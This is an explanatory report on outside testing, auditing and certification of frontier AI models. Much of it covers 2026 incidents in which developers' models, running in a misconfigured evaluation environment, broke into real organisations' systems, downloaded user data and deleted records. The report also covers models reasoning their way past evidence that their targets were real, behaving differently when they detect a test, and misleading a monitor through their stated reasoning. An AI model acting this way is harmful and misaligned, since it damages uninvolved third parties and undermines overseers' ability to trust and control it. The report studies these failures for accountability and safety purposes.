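# Third-party certification and outsourced validation of AI evaluations

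## What is delegated when outsiders test or certify an AI system

Companies that train large AI models, known as developers or labs, increasingly ask outside organisations to test those models, review the companies' own tests, or vouch for how the companies manage risk. The testing is usually called third-party evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, it might test whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it gives a novice usable help with growing a pathogen. The third-party evaluator may be a non-profit such as METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete by itself; a contractor such as Irregular, which tests hacking ability; or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

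Most of this activity concerns "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws the line at one year behind the best. Outsiders who have to decide whether to buy, insure or regulate these models cannot inspect them for themselves. Much of the relevant evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails also helps people who want to defeat it. These outsiders therefore rely on someone else's word, and third-party evaluation lets them rely on the evaluator's rather than the developer's.

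### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation are different things, though people in the field often use the terms interchangeably. A medical laboratory that tests a patient's saliva swab for COVID-19 is carrying out an evaluation, and the result concerns one sample. An inspector who compares the laboratory's records, instruments and staff training with a written standard is carrying out an audit. If an outside body also audits the factory that makes the swabs and formally states that it meets a standard for quality management, the factory holds a certification. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or a certifier is competent to do its work. In Britain the government has appointed a single body, UKAS, to make such findings, and UKAS writes in *Accreditation vs Certification* that its job is to "check the checkers".

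Accreditation is also narrow. A laboratory with accreditation to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, in UKAS's own example, does not thereby have it for other kinds of sample, or for other antigens in saliva. American practice is similar. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), which the US standards agency issued to a Colorado laboratory called iBeta, covers one field, biometrics testing, and runs for thirteen months. (ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of test laboratories.)

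In AI, an audit usually means checking a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that rigorous auditing of this kind did not yet exist for frontier developers, apart from a few early examples at the most basic level. A good deal of evaluation was taking place, however.

### Who takes what on faith

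Readers usually learn from the developer's "system card", the document that accompanies a model's release, that independent experts have tested the model. They trust that the developer has reported the findings fairly and that the experts tested the version on sale, but neither assumption is safe. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice as of December 2025, found that system cards often omitted the evaluation method and sometimes did not name the evaluator, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

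The developer trusts that the evaluator's staff know their subject, that they will keep an unreleased model secure, and that a finding of "no dangerous capability" reflects the model rather than a weak test. The evaluator must also trust the developer, because it often cannot confirm that it has received a representative version of the model and a complete set of documents.

The evaluator also supplies the equipment for the test. The model runs in an evaluation environment, which is the evaluator's set of computers, network connections and software; a "sandbox" is an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. Other software, often a second language model, marks the answers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute calibrated its automatic markers against scores from human experts, and cautions against drawing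 strong claims from automated tests alone. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports that outsiders who re-run a developer's tests often find subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original code, bias in the scoring, or results that swing with small changes in the wording of a prompt. The outsiders' own tests presumably have such faults too.

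An evaluator also has to assume that the model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, described a relevant experiment to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* His team kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes wrote in their intermediate reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models do not, so the problem has become harder to spot.

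Finally, everyone further up the chain assumes that the environment is set up as the evaluator intended. In 2026 that assumption proved wrong at both Irregular and the AI Security Institute.

### Competence, independence and access

An evaluator must know how to draw out a model's full ability and must also know the field being tested, such as virology or network intrusion. The Frontier Model Forum says people with both kinds of knowledge are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited.

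Independence means that the evaluator can report an unwelcome result without losing income or future work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, would rule out evaluators that a developer owns or governs, evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, and any payment that depends on the findings. It appears to allow an ordinary fee. Critics also look for non-financial ties. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe.

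Evaluators' access ranges from sending a model prompts, as any customer can ("black-box" access), to reading internal documents and interviewing staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that the developer decides which evaluators get access and how much. Most evaluators have had access closer to the black-box end of this range. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have involved no access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the company's internal safeguards work.

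These requirements conflict. An evaluator who works inside the company sees more but also forms friendships there. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such an arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Competence causes a similar problem. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based on interviews with firms that sell AI assurance, many evaluators have commercial relationships with the companies whose systems they might be asked to judge.

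### How developers came to rely on outsiders

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, it has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release. The British government's institute began building its testing team in November 2023. Within about a year it had reported results on four language models from major companies, run several pre-release tests, and begun to organise joint testing with its American counterpart.

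By the release of GPT-5 in 2025, outside testing of a single model covered long stretches of autonomous work, planning of laboratory experiments, offensive hacking, and scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of the model with and without its safety measures so that they could measure its raw capability, and it let several other organisations read the model's intermediate reasoning. OpenAI still set the terms. The testers signed confidentiality agreements, and the company reviewed and approved what they published.

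In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this that month, and attributes the decision to public and political pressure.

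The fullest statement of the developers' own reasons is the Frontier Model Forum report of August 2025, which gives outside assessors three possible functions:

- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work. This may mean re-running tests, typically those with surprising results or with scores close to a danger threshold. It may mean asking whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Or the assessor may follow the whole argument from test results to the decision to release.
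- **Robustness.** The assessor applies methods of its own choosing to the same safety claims, or tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation.** The assessor lends the developer expertise or extra hands, as when biosecurity specialists design a test that the company's own staff could not.

Only the first two of these are checks in the ordinary sense. A specialist who designs a test for a developer's internal use is doing the developer's work, and the Frontier Model Forum says that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about building tailored tests and adding capacity. Readers of a system card can easily miss this distinction, because the card could name the same outside firm for either kind of service.

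Outsiders may also lack the skills to run a test, in which case the developer can ask them to review its method instead. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Testing this took large-scale training runs that few organisations outside the major labs can carry out, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the method. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

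The second motive is credibility. A developer that judges its own model also wants to sell it quickly, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also offer some evidence that outside testing helps, since tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is probably the best argument for outside testing as currently practiced, but it doesn't show that a model with no reported faults is safe.

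The remaining pressure for third-party evaluation comes from governments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes it. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an annual independent audit. As quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the law has the audit cover compliance with its own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, which is narrower than assessing whether a model is dangerous. More requirements may follow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state bills, federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

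In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) objects to this gap. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the observation about the text holds regardless.

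### What the existing certificates cover

The formal certificate that AI companies most often display is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by two Geneva standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. To meet its requirements for an AI management system, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Private certification bodies do the audits; ISO itself does not inspect companies or issue certificates, as CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, explains. Linford & Co's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* describes a two-stage process followed by yearly checks over a three-year cycle. By 2026 the holders included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and IBM, in some cases for only part of their AI operations.

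Anthropic's certificate is an AI case of the full ladder from the swab example. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had issued it and that ANAB, an American accreditor, had accredited Schellman. The certificate covers a set of policies, roles and processes. A customer who sees it learns that Anthropic has a procedure for dealing with AI risk, but learns very little about what its model, Claude, will do.

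Marketing can blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a model. IBM announced certification for the management system "of IBM Granite", its family of language models, and added that the certification applies to the models. A hurried buyer could take that as a judgment of Granite itself, but Linford & Co, which sells these audits, says that certification does not endorse any AI system or model. UKAS (2022) similarly advised laboratories' customers that a supplier's quality management certificate does not show that the supplier has the technical competence to produce valid evaluations. By the same reasoning, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that an evaluator is well managed, but not that its tests work.

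ISO (2025) later introduced ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the requirements a body must meet before it certifies AI management systems. In January 2026, after a pilot programme, the British Standards Institution became the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (BMTA, *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*, 2026). Neither the standard for certifiers nor the accreditation applies to organisations that test models.

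Some schemes come closer to testing how a product behaves. Desai mentions a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which pairs an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. In June 2026, ANAB (2026) accredited a laboratory that inspects robots and other physical AI systems for safety. The laboratory belongs to the chipmaker NVIDIA and serves companies that build with NVIDIA's safety platform, Halos, so ANAB accredited an inspector with a commercial stake in what it inspects. Accreditors can evidently handle AI where recognised safety requirements exist for an inspector to apply.

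### Whether anyone accredits the evaluators of frontier models

As of November 2026, there seemed to be no working accreditation scheme for organisations that evaluate frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that qualification and accreditation standards were in early stages. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field establish an accreditation programme, which suggests that none existed. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still called the accreditation hubs and standards bodies around AI evaluation "nascent", and described a practice that depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

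The evaluators that labs used in 2026 therefore got their role through reputation, invitation and contract. In late 2025, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among its assessors. Its account of what makes such a collaboration work mentions confidentiality, secure access, payment and expertise, but not accreditation. Corporate buyers of AI testing are in much the same position. Shea Brown, founder of the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from outside whether a company is equipped for the work, and named accreditation as the first thing to build.

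There is a technical obstacle as well as an institutional one. An accreditor can judge a laboratory on a defined task, such as finding a particular antigen in saliva, because everyone agrees what a correct result looks like. Nobody has settled that for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit, and the assurance providers in Fathom's essay say they work out the criteria from scratch with each client.

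In an essay from its first year of testing, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Its discussion of "elicitation" in the same essay helps explain why. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show everything it can do, through better prompts, extra training or added software tools. A model that fails a test of bomb-making knowledge may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have asked badly. A test result therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Certifying safety would require an upper bound, and the institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to be anywhere near one. A model may also deliberately underperform because it has detected the test, a behavior called "sandbagging" that OpenAI's testers look for.

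Evaluation methods have since become more uniform. An international network of government institutes, with ten members including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers defining an evaluation's purpose, making results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and keeping proper logs. At the time, the network's members were still publishing on open questions, including what evaluators should disclose and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. The guidance is real progress on technique because evaluators can now point to shared advice they have followed, but the institute's summary includes neither a pass mark for models nor a procedure for vetting evaluators.

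British policy has also moved gradually. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, listed skill shortages and the pace of AI development among the obstacles facing assurance providers. It considered accrediting those providers but, as Tech Monitor reported, concluded that this was not viable in the immediate future. The market was too young for general requirements for certifying organisations, according to the roadmap as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). The government instead backed a consortium, which launched in June 2026. Its first-year tasks, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. A certification scheme for individual practitioners is meant to come later.

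## The Irregular incidents: one contractor's test environment, several developers

Irregular is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and its reported valuation in September 2025 was $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. In 2026 it ran some tests in an environment that should have had no internet connection but did. In a few runs, its customers' models used that connection to enter the computer systems of real organisations that had no part in the test.

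### From the first runs to the disclosures

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides a piece of information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. To measure raw capability, the developers had turned off the filters that normally block this sort of activity.

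In Anthropic's runs, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew of it until late July.

The incidents had been going on for months by then. The earliest known run dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Later runs, from April onward, involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

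Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the company's models had broken out of one of OpenAI's test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular had no part in the OpenAI incident. Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations, but by the time it published its account on July 30 it had reached only two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

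The other developers followed one at a time. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI (2026) published its account on August 4. An OpenAI model had entered a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target. (CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* gives July 29 as the date of the incident itself, but in OpenAI's account it is the date of the notice.)

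Meta's case became public through the press on August 5. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and made changes there. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta confirmed the intrusion and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", but in August it had not confirmed the changes. Meta said it had heard of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full review once it had the facts, according to CNBC reporting relayed in 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026).

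On August 7, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other customers were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. A fourth developer, Google, was also affected and was the last to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July.

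Irregular published its own post-mortem on Friday, August 14, saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". That is hard to reconcile with Google's later disclosure. So the developers and their contractor decided among themselves when the public would learn who was affected, and for several weeks the public list omitted Google.

### How the count grew

In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, counting four runs of the same test as one incident because they had all hit the same organisation.

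The review relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the gap itself in August by assembling a full set of transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The missing transcripts included the January incident with Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

In a letter of August 10, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic on what basis it could assure them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. On September 2, after receiving the company's reply, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic still had not said whether the three incidents were the only ones; there had in fact been others.

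In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. It covered many non-hacking tests and the environments in which Anthropic trains its models. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

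That is reasonably good evidence about Anthropic, but not about the other developers. OpenAI's account in August relied on Irregular's investigation, so the findings about how far the failure went came from the company whose environment had failed.

The description of the harm also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September account adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

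### From operational failure to misalignment

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. Anthropic argued that Claude had been asked to attack something, had been told that nothing around it was real, and had acted accordingly. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by the research model, its newest, which had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

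The evidence for this reading came mostly from the models' intermediate reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often hides what drives a model's behaviour. The House letter asked whether the company had tested the models' stated beliefs in any other way.

By August 31 Anthropic had changed its position, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems alongside the operational one. The September assessment calls them "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

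The new evidence came largely from experiments on the transcripts. For Mythos 5, researchers separately showed each output the model had received during its run to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the run.

The researchers also edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from chosen points in the transcript. When they restarted it just before it committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real target raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. However, the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. It gave up the original route only after an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet.

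When Anthropic reran the research model from around the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. The restraint reported in July, which had seemed reassuring, may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified the website it was attacking as a real company's, but treated the company as part of the exercise. In unedited reruns, it went on to engage with the site about 69% of the time. A banner on the site saying access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

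Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns simulate the outside world imperfectly and that other language models graded most of the results. Still, the experiments test the models' stated beliefs against evidence other than the models' own statements, which the July analysis did not do.

Anthropic still holds that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is consistent with the later findings that a network fault gave the models an opportunity and the models used it badly. But now that the models' behaviour is also seen as a problem, it is not enough for the evaluator to repair the network, because only the developer can retrain the model. Anthropic reports that its own pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

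### Where the accounts conflict

Irregular and Anthropic agree that the internet connection was a mistake and that the models did not break out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying so. The two companies' accounts differ on several other points.

| | Irregular | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Human oversight" in choosing a fictional company's name; internet access unintentionally available | A misunderstanding between the two companies that left internet access open |
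| Scenarios involved | One | A different one for each incident |
| Prompt | Gave the target's name and its internal addresses | Set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Frequency | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | 6 of the first 141,006 runs reviewed |
| What it shows about the models | Nothing notable about any particular model | By September: biased reasoning and recklessness, worst in Mythos 5 |

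The accounts conflict most plainly on the number of scenarios involved. Irregular's post states that the issue originated in a single scenario, a test in which the fictional company shared its name with a real domain. The shared name explains the Opus 4.7 incident and OpenAI's, but not the other three at Anthropic, where the models reached organisations with no such resemblance to the target. All of the incidents involved the open connection. Irregular's description may be accurate for the problem that several of its customers shared, but it is too narrow for the environment as a whole.

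Irregular writes that different models targeted the domain a limited number of times. During its run, Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the real site with names typical of a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. So because of the name collision, one poorly secured organisation seems to have suffered intrusions by more than one developer's models without noticing any of them.

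The accounts of the cause don't make clear who chose which settings or what each side thought had been agreed. "Misunderstanding" suggests that the two companies had different ideas of the set-up, while "misconfiguration", which Anthropic also uses, suggests that someone got a setting wrong. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but in the same post it defends internet access as sometimes necessary and promises to document each test's set-up more clearly to prevent future misunderstandings. In a letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, asked for a specific description of the misconfiguration by September 7.

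The two frequencies are consistent, since six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Neither is very informative, because both denominators include many runs in which the model may have had no particular reason to look for another target. The share of bad runs within each affected scenario would be more informative, but neither company has published it.

The accounts also differ over who noticed the problem. Irregular writes that it identified the problem "as part of our review", and later mentions working with a customer on it. By Anthropic's chronology, Anthropic found the incidents and told Irregular three days later, which is how Irregular learned that its test environment was online. Irregular then told the other developers.

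Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations for a single assessment and has 48 to 72 hours to deliver. Anthropic's bad runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. That schedule leaves little time for anyone to read a long transcript before the customer wants the result, which helps explain how the incidents could happen.

### How much reading would have caught it

Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to detect because they were rare. Anthropic admits that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The size of the random sample that would have been needed to detect the incidents can be calculated.

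Suppose a reviewer picks a fraction *f* of the 141,006 transcripts at random, and recognises a bad run whenever one is in the sample. Each of the six bad runs has a probability of 1 − *f* of being left out. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^6.

A 1% sample, about 1,400 transcripts, has a 1 − 0.99^6 chance, or about 6%, of including at least one of the six relevant transcripts. A 10% sample has about a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to sample about 39% of the transcripts, or about 55,000.

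Even then, the reviewer has probably not found everything. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation and the other two organisations appear in one run each, so a 39% sample has only about a 13% chance of containing evidence of all three incidents. In practice, one discovery would lead to a wider search, as it did at Anthropic, so finding the first bad run matters most.

It is optimistic to assume that the reviewer recognises every bad run in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, a 10% review succeeds about 26% of the time instead of 47%. Reviewers are likely to miss some because the trouble often starts late. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company only after more than 1,800 of about 2,070 actions. Nearly everything in a hacking test also looks like an attack, so the usual alarms go off constantly.

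Automated reviewers can also rely too heavily on a model's own account of its situation. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

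The calculation is discouraging for random review, but the fault could have been found in simpler ways. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is much easier than judging whether a model has behaved well, and an evaluator can do it before the first run by trying to connect. Network logs would also have shown traffic to outside addresses without anyone having to interpret a transcript. In his September letter, Casar asked whether such logs existed and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He had also asked this in August, and Anthropic had not answered.

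### Who had to check, and who answers

Irregular built the environment, so it was best placed to verify that the environment was sealed. But Anthropic's prompt contained the false statement about internet access, and Anthropic had removed the filters that, by its own account, would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic wrote in July that running models this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A developer that relies this much on containment has good reason to ask for proof of it.

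Anthropic more or less accepts this. It listed steps both companies could have taken, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs in real time. On August 31 it admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and it wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

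In July Anthropic also said that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This does not establish who is legally liable.

Anthropic told the affected organisations itself, and by September reported that it had notified all of them. The other cases are less clear. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified" without saying by whom, and Irregular wrote that it had "ensured" notification. Blunt Rochester asked Meta when it had informed the organisation in its case. The organisations Anthropic reached had detected nothing, so a victim's only protection was the willingness of a developer or its contractor to disclose the incident. The House members also asked whether Anthropic had protocols for telling governments and affected parties about such incidents. Casar's follow-up lists this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

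ComplexDiscovery notes that no public report discloses the contract terms, so it is unknown how they divide responsibility. It adds that the obvious precautions, such as network separation and continuous monitoring, are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. A court deciding a negligence claim would therefore have little to measure the parties' conduct against.

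Several laws might still apply. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on unauthorised access to computers. It fits awkwardly because its central offences require intent, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular appears to have intended an intrusion. The Record added that a breach involving live data would typically have to be reported to regulators under British and European data protection law, and would carry legal risk for the victim as well as for Anthropic.

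California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm from arguing that the system acted autonomously. That helps a victim against these parties as a group, but according to an article reposted by ImmuniWeb, an application security firm, the law doesn't settle which of them is liable.

As of September, none of the organisations that models had entered through Irregular's environment seemed to have filed a public lawsuit. The Record asked Anthropic and Irregular whether any of the organisations was considering legal action and whether police had been in touch, but neither company responded. The organisations remain unnamed, so outsiders can't ask them. Hugging Face's chief executive has said that he does not plan to sue OpenAI over its separate breach.

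Political pressure has led to letters but no penalties. The 22 House members raised the possibility that Anthropic had been negligent and called for hearings and a full investigation. They asked the company whether it had verified the integrity of Irregular's environment and why Irregular had not detected the incidents. Casar called Anthropic's August 24 reply insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs, and demanded full answers by September 15.

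Commercial pressure has been mild too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI thanked Irregular publicly and said they looked forward to continuing the partnership. One reason may be that they have few alternatives, which limits how far they can punish a supplier's mistake. The head of one AI start-up told CNBC, according to 凤凰网, that Irregular is among the few organisations technically able to do this kind of testing for leading developers.

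### Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them under conditions, published on August 31, that apply to every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards. The conditions fall under four headings, each of which addresses something that went wrong.

Tests should run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, where the only permitted connection is to the interface through which the evaluator reaches the model. The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation. These measures address the root failure, an open connection that nobody had tested, and would probably have prevented all four incidents on their own.

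To validate the sandbox before the run, the evaluator should have the model under test look for weaknesses in it and then, under close human supervision, try to get out. This would mainly help prevent escapes like the one OpenAI suffered, since Claude had no barrier to overcome. But it would very likely have revealed the open connection too, because Mythos 5 was on the real internet by about its thirtieth action.

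The evaluator must also confirm that the task is solvable. Anthropic explains that a model whose target is offline tends to look for other ways to finish, and the research model did start scanning outside systems after it failed to reach its intended target. But a check before the run would not have caught the problem in the January incident, where Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable partway through by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, not in Irregular's environment. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run.

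Giving a model a working way to quit seems to matter a good deal. Anthropic later reran the research model from near the point where it had found its target offline, with instructions that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model abandoned the task within four turns every time. None of the four headings covers this kind of exit.

Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and should phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that then finds itself online has a reason to conclude that the internet is fake.

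The experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that this could help considerably, since clear notice that it lacked permission stopped most or all of its attacks. The results for Mythos 5 are less encouraging. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Those reruns started from points where the model was already misbehaving, so an instruction given at the outset may work better, but evaluators would be unwise to count on it over a run of many hours.

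A live monitor that knows the exercise's limits should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the run if the model crosses one of those limits. This addresses the failure to notice the incidents for months. Network traffic may be the most useful of the three to watch, because Mythos 5's stated reasoning easily misled one of Anthropic's older monitors. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, catch these behaviours reliably.

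The conditions do not directly cover the choice of fictional names. On its own initiative, Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, because someone may have registered a domain that was free when the test was written. It has also promised more human review of what models do during tests, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

The conditions are sensible, and most of them are a small burden compared with the damage. Anthropic wrote them and asks evaluators to commit to them, but no third party confirms that anyone complies. The company whose model is being tested also now sets terms for how the tester must work. That is hard to object to on safety grounds, but it gives the developer more say over who may test its models and how, on top of its control over access. OpenAI announced its own review of much the same issues, including isolation, stop conditions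 and how quickly evaluators must report an incident.

### The case for internet access in tests

Irregular argues that some tests should not run offline, because controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". Real attackers use the internet to research their targets and find tools, it says, so a test that cuts the model off may understate how much the model could help them. This is a serious argument when the test is meant to decide whether a model is safe to release. An underestimate could put a dangerous model on the market, which might do far more harm than a few accidental intrusions.

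The developers partly agree. Anthropic's conditions allow tests that need the internet, provided that Anthropic and the evaluator can determine whether they could detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared limits. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own incident that summer, had deliberately turned on internet access so that models would work under conditions closer to a real attacker's.

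Anthropic's later experiments give another reason, which concerns models' behavior rather than their capabilities. Anthropic built simulated versions of the faulty exercise and ran each model through them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that its surroundings were in some way fake. When a model recognizes a simulation, an evaluator can't infer with much confidence how it would treat real systems.

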